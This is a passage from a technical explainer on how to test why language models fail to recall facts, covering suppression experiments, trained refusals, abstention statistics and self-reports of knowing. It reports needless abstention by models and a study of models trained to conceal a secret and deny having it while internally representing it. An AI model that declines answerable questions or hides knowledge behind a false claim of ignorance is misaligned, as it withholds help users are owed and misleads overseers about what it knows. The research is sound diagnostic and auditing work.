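If no other token matters, the right token's probability falls from 73 to 12 percent in both cases. Removing the last layer's contribution would also repair the answer in both, so a successful repair doesn't distinguish them, and the tester has to check which logit moved. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is best to compare the right token's logit with those of several other plausible answers, not just the competitor's.

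*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found late layers that overrode better answers. The researchers gave models classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, after a series of worked examples with wrong labels. Using the logit lens, they found that accuracy in the early layers was similar after correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, then diverged sharply. After incorrectly labeled examples, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 37.4 percent to 47.7 percent when the researchers removed everything after layer 16. Removing only the attention parts of the late layers raised accuracy almost as much, while removing only the feed-forward parts had very little effect.

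They traced much of the effect to attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part. Some late heads attended to the wrong labels and copied them. Removing five such heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9 percent. This is good causal evidence of an override, but copying a wrong label mainly strengthens a competitor. The wrong label also came from the prompt, whereas in most failures of factual recall the prompt doesn't supply the wrong answer. The benefit of stopping early also varied, with accuracy rising by less than a percentage point in the larger GPT-NeoX.

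### Components that lower a token

Some attention heads attend to a word that has already appeared and lower its logit, which researchers call copy suppression. In a sentence such as "Anna and Paul were in the kitchen, and Paul gave the cup to", the next word should be "Anna", but a model may tend to repeat "Paul". Suppression helps here because it lowers the logit of the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified such heads in three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Replacing a head's output with its average weakened the model's preference for the right name, and the head's own output lowered the repeated name's logit by 2 to 7.

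When a question is negated, its original answer becomes wrong, so a model might have to switch from "Red" to "Blue". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) measured the two answers separately after restoring part of one head's output in Gemma 3 12B to its value before the negation. The original answer became about 14 percent more probable, and the new one about 3 percent less. Most of the change was therefore in the suppressed answer itself, which is what to look for when testing for suppression. But the effect is small, and again the suppressed answer was the wrong one.

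Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that models suppress right answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, they asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The models did little better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3, yet probes could recover the count from the word's last token more than 80 percent of the time in most layers. The researchers conclude that the models had computed the right count and that the last layers suppressed it. But a probe might learn to work out the count from information about the letters, in which case the model need not have counted them.

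Datta and colleagues measure suppression as the probability of the answer the model gives minus that of the right one. This difference also grows when a wrong answer gains probability, which is the problem shown in the table above. Qwen2.5 3B answered "1" to nearly everything, and its final layer raised the probability of "1" considerably, so much of the effect could come from the model promoting a default answer. The researchers also found a head in this model's last layer that may suppress the right count. When they copied in the head's output from a run with a different question, the right count became less favoured. The decisive test would be to remove the head from a failed run and see whether the right count recovers.

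Other recent experiments looked for late suppression, or for a single component that caused an error, and did not find it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) began with the hypothesis that late feed-forward layers suppress the rejected answer in choices involving time. Patching the outputs of these layers changed the log-probability of the favoured answer more than that of the rejected one, so the layers mainly promoted an answer that attention had already favoured.

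*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tested attention heads one at a time on mathematical problems where a model wrote the wrong sign. Removing one suspected head changed the answer in none of 147 cases and reduced the wrong sign's lead by an average of only 0.17 logits. Removing several feed-forward parts together reduced it by 2.52. The wrong sign seems to have depended on several components, but the smaller lead doesn't show whether they promoted the wrong sign or suppressed the right one. The study also shows why a head shouldn't be judged only by its direct effect on the logits. In a Gemma model, some late heads had no direct effect on the sign, but removing them still changed the wrong sign's lead because later feed-forward parts used their output.

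Suppression therefore does occur, but none of these experiments clearly shows it blocking a correct fact the model had recalled. Until a removal test shows suppression, weak support for the correct answer or a strong competitor is the safer diagnosis.

### Testing the bus question for suppression

The bus question would be a good candidate for a removal test because the right answer, "Volvo", already appears in the question, and an attention head that lowers the scores of repeated words might have lowered its score. This is only a guess, but a tester with access to Gemma's weights could check it as follows.

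1. Confirm that the calculated logits reproduce the model's output, and record those of "Volvo", "BMW" and several other vehicle makers, such as "Scania".
2. Find late heads that attend from the last position to "Volvo", and replace the output of each with its average over many similar questions.
3. See whether "Volvo" rises compared with the other makers, and not just compared with "BMW".
4. Repeat the replacement with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.
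5. Let the model write the full reply, since a better score for "Volvo" may still be too low to win.

Another useful test is to try the same replacement on a question that mentions Volvo but has a different answer, such as which company bought Volvo Cars in 2010. If "Volvo" rises there as well, the head lowers repeated words in general. The head could still have contributed to the "BMW" error, but restoring "Volvo" by removing the head would not be evidence that the model had recalled who makes the bus.

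## Checking whether training made the model decline to answer

A model may give the first token of an apology a higher probability than the right answer. When it replies "I don't know", it may have failed to recall the answer, or it may have learned in training to decline under conditions that only partly depend on whether it has the answer. The reply contains no wrong answer to examine, so the tester has to find out what made the model decline.

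### Declining by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. The researchers used attribution graphs to compare how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a familiar name, Michael Jordan, and an unfamiliar one, Michael Batkin. The model chose pickleball when it continued a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, but when a user asked for the sport in one word, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

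The graph for the first token of the apology, together with one for Jordan, suggests the following sequence.

1. Features related to sports favour naming a sport.
2. Features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an apology.
3. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. These also seem to be on by default, since a general feature for first names helps activate them.
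4. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.
5. For Jordan, this inhibition lets "Basketball" through. For Batkin there is too little of it, and the apology outweighs the sports.

On this account, the model declines to answer unless something it recognises prevents it, so it doesn't have to detect that a fact is missing. The researchers tested this on four questions by changing the "known answer" features, sometimes along with the "known entity" features.

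| Question | Usual reply | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Weakened | Eventually an apology |

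The Jordan result matters most here because the model certainly had the answer and sometimes stopped giving it. But the researchers caused that failure by changing the activity of the model's features, and they don't show an unaltered model declining a question it could answer. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

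The account does suggest how a needless refusal could arise. A model might have read about Bobby Paterson, the bassist of Love and Money, in only one Wikipedia paragraph. That could be enough for it to complete the paragraph correctly, but not for the band's name to activate the features that suppress an apology. The model would then decline the question even though it encodes the fact.

### Features for known and unknown names

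Other models contain similar features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on facts about them. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. Using sparse autoencoders, they then looked for features with a high separation score:

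separation = share of known names on which the feature is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

For unknown-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that responded only to famous basketball players could not come first. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James" and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown". Changing the film title "12 Angry Men" to "20 Angry Men" activated the second feature instead of the first.

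The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which normally declined some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The patterns were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

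Altering the weights gives better evidence than the strengthening experiment, which added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself. Adding such a large vector shows that the feature can cause refusals, but not how much it contributes to ordinary ones. The researchers found the features in the base model, before chat training, so chat training probably connected existing features to declining to answer.

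Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known. In the three-step account of recall, these heads extract facts. A model that wrongly treats a name as unknown may therefore become both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve the answer.

Models also decline for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three in Qwen3-4B: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional, and a harmful request. For each, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant part. One pair might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. From 64 such pairs they calculated

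direction = average state for prompts to decline − average state for prompts to answer

Adding this direction in the middle layers generally made the model decline more, and subtracting it made the model decline less. Random directions had no effect. The three directions partly overlapped, and changing one affected whether the model declined for the other two reasons. The model is small, but the overlap is a reason not to infer why a model declined from the wording of its response. For example, a model that learned to protect people's privacy may write that it lacks information about a private person.

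### A familiar name is not a known fact

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite error on the question about Andrej Karpathy, naming a famous deep learning paper that he had no part in writing. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the apology, and then made a plausible guess because it didn't know any of his papers. A feature labelled "known answer" can therefore be active when the model doesn't know the answer.

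Ferrando and colleagues' labels have a similar limit. A film counts as known if the model gets its director and release date right, even if the model has never stored the screenwriter's name. The researchers also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones before the model replies. The best one in Gemma 2B had an AUC of 0.73, so it was informative but far from reliable for individual answers.

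*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both familiarity and accuracy in four versions of the Polish model Bielik. Each version received questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly at every model size, with an AUC of at least 0.99. Brzezinka also asked each model five times who each of 42 famous athletes was.

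| Model size | Athletes described correctly every time, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grades are too harsh because some replies failed only for hitting a length limit, but the lenient grades still show a large gap. The smallest model could tell famous athletes from invented ones, but it usually made a serious mistake when describing the famous ones, often adding achievements such as a championship the person never won.

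The Bielik models also almost never declined. Two thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented, yet an audit of 2,520 replies found only two refusals and one hedged answer. So a clear internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names isn't enough to make a model decline. Training linked that difference to declining in Claude and Gemma, but apparently never did so in the Bielik models.

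A model can also be wrong when it says a subject is familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20 percent of invented names as those of specific people. A tester should therefore ask about the particular fact, and treat a model's claim to recognise the subject as very weak evidence that it has the answer.

### How current models trade errors against abstentions

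AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge on 41 topics, which models take without web search. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, then divides by the number of questions. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so it gains by answering only when *p* is above one half.

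In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1. We can't tell from this score alone how often the model declined to answer. A model would score 0.57 if it answered 72 percent of questions correctly, answered 15 percent wrongly and declined 13 percent, but also if it answered 62 percent correctly, answered 5 percent wrongly and declined 33 percent.

Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two net scores are in fact equal, the additional answers were split evenly between right and wrong, which would suggest that Mythos 5.1 could answer roughly half of the questions it no longer declined. This inference is rough because Mythos 5.1 may also have learned facts that Mythos 5 lacked.

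A model can be more accurate than others and still guess more readily than many of them when it doesn't know the answer. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of giving a wrong answer.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) found even larger differences between models. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them decline to answer. When the right answer was among the options, OpenAI's models had both the lowest and highest rates of declining, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.0 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.2 percent and Astra at 63.0 percent. The Gemini models declined 6.0 to 6.4 percent of the time and the Claude models 36.1 to 48.5 percent.

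These figures include questions that the models couldn't answer, so the researchers ran a more revealing test in which they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that had been choosing the right answer because it knew it should now decline much more often. On average, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically clear in just two models. The largest rise in any model was 11.1 points. Terra can have declined at most that percentage of the altered questions, so it chose a wrong option at least 88 percent of the time. Abstention in these models evidently depended more on a general tendency to decline than on whether a correct option was available.

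Models can choose to decline because the option is there. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on reasoning questions with the options "True", "False" and "Unknown". Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often models chose the third option by no more than 6.2 points, so they were often choosing it because it was the extra option, whatever its label. But this doesn't imply that they had a hidden answer. When models abstained on answerable questions, their written reasoning favoured the right answer 40.6 percent of the time and the opposite answer 37.4 percent of the time, which is not a clear difference.

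### Counting needless abstentions

For diagnosis, an abstention is needless if the model could have answered the question correctly. Itai and colleagues' over-abstention rate instead measures the share of answerable questions that a model declines, where a question is answerable if it is clear, harmless and about something real. If a model declines a question about the author of an obscure novel it has never read about, the reply therefore counts as over-abstention, even though declining may be right.

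To find needless abstentions, the tester has to ask the declined questions again and require an answer. Suppose a model gets 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each and may decline any of them. It answers 600 correctly and 200 wrongly, and declines 200. When the tester asks those 200 again without letting it decline, the model gets 80 right.

Some of the 80 will be lucky guesses. If the model has the answer to *x* questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the others, then

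*x* + (200 − *x*) / 4 = 80

and *x* = 40. So 20 percent of its abstentions were needless, not 40 percent. If it had the answer to all 600 questions that it first got right, it had 640 answers in total and withheld about 6 percent of them. The two rates answer different questions. The first describes how well the model chooses what to decline, and the second how much of its knowledge a user misses.

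Preventing this model from declining to answer would raise its accuracy from 60 to 68 percent but lower its net score from 0.40 to 0.36, because 120 of the 200 new answers would be wrong.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports results on mathematics problems, where lucky guesses are less common. It trained several versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers, then gave the problems that each version declined to a version trained without a penalty. That version solved 88.5 percent of all the problems, but only 33.6 percent of those declined by the version trained with a penalty of 1. The abstentions were therefore concentrated on harder problems, though the version without a penalty could still solve a third of them.

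The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined about a third of all problems, and the version trained without a penalty solved 75.2 percent of these. So for about a quarter of all problems, the cautious version declined to answer and the other version found the solution. Because the two versions were trained differently, this is only an estimate of how many problems the cautious version declined but could have solved.

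Those abstentions may still have been sensible. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs λ points, answering pays only when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent sure. A success rate of 75 percent is well below that, so declining gave a higher training score on average than answering. This can be true even when a test shows that the model could have given the answer.

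### Models trained to keep a secret

Ordinarily, when a model refuses to answer, nobody can be certain that it knows the answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training models to use a piece of information but deny having it.

They made three kinds of model. The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. The word never appears in its training examples, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The second, also based on Gemma 2 9B, gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it.

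The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the first kind of model to pick any word and give hints about it, to see whether it kept picking the secret word. On tests like this, the trained models did far better than the originals, and about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

A second, smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using the output of various tools. It had one guess at the word, one at the gender and five at the instruction. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders consistently raised its success rate, but the most effective methods worked entirely through text, by having the secret-keeping model continue a passage that someone else had begun. This is useful for testers without access to the weights, although the comparison comes from models that had learned to conceal one particular thing.

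Random guesses at the gender would be right half the time, and hints about gold can give the word away to anyone, so the researchers compared each tool's success rate with those of simpler baselines. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated training text, because a model trained on a few hundred examples about one secret might carry unusually obvious traces of it.

In one published example, a model denied having any information about the user's gender while its middle layers contained strong signals for "female". This shows that a model can represent an answer while writing an ordinary statement of ignorance, which readers can't tell from an honest one by its wording. The researchers chose their clearest examples to publish, so we don't know from this one how strong the signal usually is.

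Secret-keeping models are most useful for checking a tester's methods. If a method can't find a secret known to be there, its failure to find an answer behind an ordinary refusal is only weak evidence that the model lacks one. Success is less informative, because these models use their secret repeatedly, whereas a model that declines to name a bassist may never have used that fact and may represent it much more weakly, if at all.

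### Signs of a trained refusal

Suppose a model replies that it doesn't know which bassist formed Love and Money. Four comparisons help show whether training made it decline to answer or it failed to recall the name. The last two require access to the model's logits or weights.

| Test | Trained refusal | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Use a format that calls for an answer, such as completing a sentence | "Bobby Paterson" in most replies | Wrong names, often different ones |
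| Ask for other facts about the band | The model declines nearly all of them | It answers some and misses others |
| Compare the first tokens of several bassists' names, leaving out the apology | Paterson's has the highest logit | Another name leads, or none stands out |
| Weaken the features that favour declining | The right name appears | A guess appears, as with Batkin and chess |

A model that no longer declines will write some name even when it doesn't have the answer, so the tester should repeat the first and last tests with an invented band to check that Paterson isn't its default guess.

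The second test applies to refusals caused by an unfamiliar subject. If a model has instead learned to decline one type of question, such as questions about private addresses, it may answer everything else about the same person. The tester can then ask that type of question about a very famous subject, for example by asking for the address of a head of state's official residence. If the model declines that too, it probably isn't declining because it lacks the knowledge.

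Some results will not fit clearly into either column. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the feature that caused refusals also reduced the model's attention to the name, so a model may decline and, once it stops declining, still get the answer wrong. A tester with access to the weights can check for this by copying the state at "Love and Money" from a prompt that the model answers correctly into the one it declines. If the model then answers "Bobby Paterson" instead of apologizing, the same problem probably made it misjudge the band as unfamiliar and fail to recall the bassist.

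## Judging the model's own report that it cannot recall

A model may write that it knows the answer but can't recall it. It is then claiming both that it has stored the fact and that something is stopping it from producing the fact. The tests described so far can check both claims. It is less clear whether the reply is itself evidence for either, because people often write such sentences and the model may be imitating them from its training text.

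The model's report might depend on an internal signal, a state in the network that differs between facts the model has stored and facts it hasn't. The model might instead infer from the question and its own failed attempts that this is the kind of fact it would have stored. Or it might imitate what a person would write at that point, whether or not it has the answer. An inferred report can still be useful, because models store more facts about famous subjects, but an imitated one is no evidence of whether the model has stored the fact. Answer-thrashing transcripts can't settle which explanation is right, because the model's comments follow a wrong answer that it can read in its own text.

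### When people feel sure of a word

Psychologists have had a similar debate about people's feeling of knowing. On the direct-access view, the feeling comes from a check of memory that detects the missing word even though recall has failed. On the inferential view, which Asher Koriat set out in 1993, people infer that they know the word from whatever else comes to mind, and they feel surer when more comes to mind. Both views predict Hart's finding that people recognise more of the answers they feel they know. The inferential view predicts it because people usually remember more about things they know. To separate the views, an experiment has to change what comes to mind without changing what is in memory, or check whether what comes to mind is accurate.

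Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, checked the clues people gave about answers they could not recall. Students tried to answer 80 general knowledge questions that had one-word answers. When they failed, they said whether the answer was on the tip of their tongue and gave any details they could, such as its first letter. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* gives the main results and a recognition figure from earlier research.

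| | In the state (%) | Not in the state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter guesses that were right | about 11 | about 8 |
| Guesses that people believed were right | 58 | 7 |
| Answers recognised in a multiple-choice test (earlier research) | 55 | 42 |

People's confidence in their guesses roughly matched their accuracy outside the tip-of-the-tongue state, but was about five times too high within it. Brown had concluded in 1991 that the state often gives access to a word's first letter, and the students in Brown and McNeill's 1966 study got it right about half the time. Some of the difference from these earlier findings may come from how cases were counted, because the 1966 figure covers only cases in which the student turned out to know the word.

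Still, people later recognised more answers when they had been in a tip-of-the-tongue state than when they had not, so the feeling is some evidence that they know the answer. The illusion is mainly about the fragments of the answer they seem to recall, most of which are wrong. Cleary suggests that people may notice that the question is familiar, take this as a sign that something relevant is in memory, and search for it. On that account, the feeling causes the search that produces the fragments.

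Lee, Pournaghdali and Schwartz (2023), in *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces*, varied the clue by asking 429 people to name celebrities from 396 photographs shown at three levels of clarity. When people couldn't recall a name, they reported more tip-of-the-tongue states for clearer photographs, but clarity made no difference to how often they recognised the right name afterwards. The sharpness of a photograph can't change whether someone has learned a name, so this result favours the inferential view. The evidence is imperfect because people also recalled more names from clearer photographs, so the names they failed to recall were not quite the same at each level.

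### What a model's prediction depends on

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, tested whether models could predict their own success. P(True) is the probability a model gives to an answer being right after seeing it, and P(IK) is the probability it gives to knowing the answer. Models were fairly good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. P(IK) is closer to a feeling of knowing, but the model makes that prediction before trying to answer, whereas people judge whether they know something after they have tried and failed to recall it.

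Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the psychologists' term for a judgement of this kind, without implying that models feel anything. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and calculated

*J* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

*J* predicted whether the model's greedy answer was right with an AUC of 0.52 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), which is close to guessing, and 0.82 for the largest (32 billion). Larger models therefore have some basis for the judgement, but they too often judge that they can answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B classified 88 percent of the questions it got right as answerable, and 68 percent of those it got wrong.

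Fu and colleagues call the second kind of yes an illusion, which is too harsh a label for diagnosing recall failures. If a model answers wrongly but would pick the right answer from a list, its yes was a bad prediction of recall but may have been a good judgement about what it has stored. Their experiment can't show whether it was, because they scored only the model's own answers and never tested recognition.

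Other results from the same study suggest that the model's judgement depends heavily on what it has just read. The study trained Qwen2.5 7B to predict its own correctness, then put short pieces of text in front of 1,460 questions, excluding any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average *J* | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8 |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4 |
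| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6 |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51.0 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 39.7 |

Replacing unrelated words with related ones raised *J* by 0.49 but accuracy by only 5 points. Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. This resembles the result with celebrity photographs, with related text in place of a sharper picture. However, most of the difference in *J* comes from a fall after unrelated text, and the model may have become less likely to say yes just because the prompt looked odd.

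The judgement was also higher when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Among 1,149 questions on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong, *J* averaged 0.41 when the answers were scattered and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same one, though only 31 questions were in the second group. A model that always answers "BMW" to the bus question might therefore claim to know the answer because it produces "BMW" so readily. The researchers note that they didn't run these tests on the untrained model, so the training may have taught the model to rely on such cues.

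They also changed what the model knew, using ordinary training on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on those questions from 68 to 87 percent, but the AUC of its judgements about them fell from 0.70 to 0.46. If the judgements simply reflected which facts the model had stored, the AUC should not have fallen. But after this training the model said yes to almost everything, so the training may have disrupted how it uses "yes" and "no", in which case we learn little about how it judged before.

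### Information that only the model has

A model's report that it cannot recall an answer can be a reading of an internal signal only if the model's states contain information about its own success that an outsider couldn't work out from the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to test for such information. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained one probe on the model's own states at the end of a question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. They trained rival probes to make the same prediction from other models' states for the same question.

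On the full sets of questions, probes on another model's states did about as well as the model's own probe for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe on Llama's states could predict Qwen's success largely by predicting Llama's. The researchers therefore compared the probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own probe did better in all nine factual comparisons, across three models and three datasets, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

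The contrast makes sense because the difficulty of the algebra is apparent from the problem itself, whereas whether a model has stored a bassist's name depends on that model's training. The advantage for facts also appeared only after the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieval.

However, the amount of private information appears to be small. One version of the experiment added a larger model as a rival and looked at TriviaQA questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. The published differences imply that, averaged over layers, the AUC was about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the best rival. At the best layers, the figures were about 0.56 and 0.48. The comparison also favours Gemma's own probe, because a rival's probe partly reflects the rival's own success, and on these questions the rival succeeds exactly when Gemma fails. The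 result is good evidence that private information about facts exists, but it probably overstates how much of that information an outsider lacks. It also comes from trained probes, so it doesn't show that a model uses the information when it writes about what it knows.

### Information that doesn't reach the report

A probe can read more from a model's states than the model can put into words. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) show this in *Structured but Silent* for a task unrelated to recall. They sorted user requests by whether each request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or reasoning, and whether it changed something in the world, such as by booking a flight. On 920 requests, probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time. The same models, classifying the requests in words after seeing four examples, were right 54 to 69 percent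 of the time.

Much of this gap probably comes from the probes' training on the labels rather than from knowledge that the models can't express. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, and some of the labelling rules were arbitrary. For example, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. Simple classifiers trained on only the words of the same 1,600 requests scored 83 to 86 percent, which also beats every model's verbal answers. The probes did pick up something the text classifiers missed, since they scored 58 to 62 percent on requests with misleading wording, compared with 36 to 39 percent for the text classifiers.

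Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give stronger evidence that some internal content is easier to report than the rest. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream would alter the final state at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*ₗ. The lens then scores every token as

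softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

where *h* is the state at that layer and *W* contains the readout's vectors. Without *J*ₗ, this is the ordinary logit lens. With it, the scores show which words a state tends to make the model write at some point, even if it isn't about to write them now.

They used the lens to split the representation of a concept in two. One part, made up of a few of these word directions, accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. In one experiment, the model thought of something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When they replaced the small part with the corresponding part for another sport, that sport became one of the model's five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the rest, scaled to the same size, had that effect in 5 percent.

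This is partly true by construction, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. Still, it means that a model can represent a concept strongly in ways that hardly affect what it writes when someone asks about it. The model can also use such content. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed almost no number words. When Claude was asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the reply. Changing them while Claude was only continuing the passage did not affect where it broke the line.

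The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that can run without the reportable part, so a model could fail to recall a fact and have nothing to report about the failure. Asking a question can also bring content into the reportable part, so a model's reply to "Do you know this?" may reflect what the question brought up rather than the model's state when it failed.

Another experiment adapted a test from earlier research on introspection, which Anthropic studied in 2025. The model reads that someone may have implanted a thought in its internal states, and has to name the thought. The researchers added the direction for a concept while the model read the prompt, and in most trials the model named that concept. For example, it named lightning when they added the direction for "lightning". But when they added nothing and started the model's reply with a claim to have detected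 a thought, the most probable next word was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already prominent while the model was reading the prompt. A report of "elephant" would have matched something in the model's internal states, but it would still have been false because nobody had implanted that thought.

A model's claim to know a name it cannot recall is harder to support than its claim to be thinking of lightning. If the name were in the reportable part of the model's internal state, the model could presumably just write it. The claim has to rest on something else the model can report, perhaps the familiarity of the subject, which known-entity features track.

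### Comparing claims with recognition

Hart's method of recall, judgement and recognition needs little change to work on a model.

1. Ask the model several hundred factual questions, each in several fresh conversations, and keep 100 that it gets wrong in most of its replies.
2. Show it each question again with one of its failed replies, and ask whether it would recognise the right answer in a list. It has to say yes or no before it sees any options.
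3. In a new conversation, ask the question with four options. The wrong ones should be plausible, and their order should change over several tries.
4. Compare how often it recognises the answers it claimed with how often it recognises the others.

Suppose the model claims 40 of the 100 answers and recognises 28 of those 40, or 70 percent. It recognises 24 of the 60 it doesn't claim, or 40 percent. If claims were unrelated to recognition, a gap that large would occur by chance in well under one test in a hundred. With so few questions, though, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 49 points.

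Some of the recognised answers are lucky guesses. Correcting for them in the same way as for needless abstentions gives real recognition rates of 60 percent for the claimed answers and 20 percent for the others, which makes the claims look better.

When the model claims to know an answer it can't state, it has a 70 percent chance of picking the right one, compared with 52 percent across all 100 questions. This is useful, but running the recognition test on the question is quick and more informative. The absence of a claim is weak evidence of ignorance, because the model hadn't claimed to know 24 of the 52 answers it picked correctly.

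### Ruling out familiarity and the visible text

The gap between 70 and 40 percent could come entirely from the topics. Suppose the tester sorts the same 100 questions by whether the model can answer other questions about the same subject, and finds this:

| Subject | Recognised when claimed | Recognised when not claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 26 of 32 (81%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Unfamiliar | 2 of 8 (25%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
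| All | 28 of 40 (70%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The model claims to know more answers about familiar subjects and also recognises more of them, but within each row its claims don't help predict which answers it will recognise. If the gap had stayed near 30 points in both rows, familiarity could not have explained it.

The best version of this control compares questions about the same subject. If the model can't name a band's bassist or its producer, and claims it would recognise only one of them, the band's familiarity can't explain the difference. The tester can also make the topic more familiar by adding related text before the question that doesn't contain the answer, as Fu and colleagues did. If the model then claims more often that it would recognise the answer, but doesn't actually recognise it more often, its claims depend at least partly on the topic.

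A second model can show how much of the pattern is visible in the text. It gets the same 100 questions and the first model's failed replies, but not the first model's internal states, and chooses the 40 answers that the first model is most likely to recognise. It should also get many worked examples from other questions, since Choo and colleagues' simple text classifiers did well once they had enough examples. If the first model recognises about 28 of the 40 chosen answers, its own claims predict recognition no better than the second model's choices do.

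If it recognises only 22, its claims may draw on something that isn't in the text. But a difference of six answers could easily be luck, so this comparison needs several hundred failures. It also helps to give the second model the recognition test and to look separately at the answers that only one of the two models recognises. Otherwise the second model could do well just by predicting what it would recognise itself. Agreement between models hid the effect that Ashuach and colleagues were looking for in this way.

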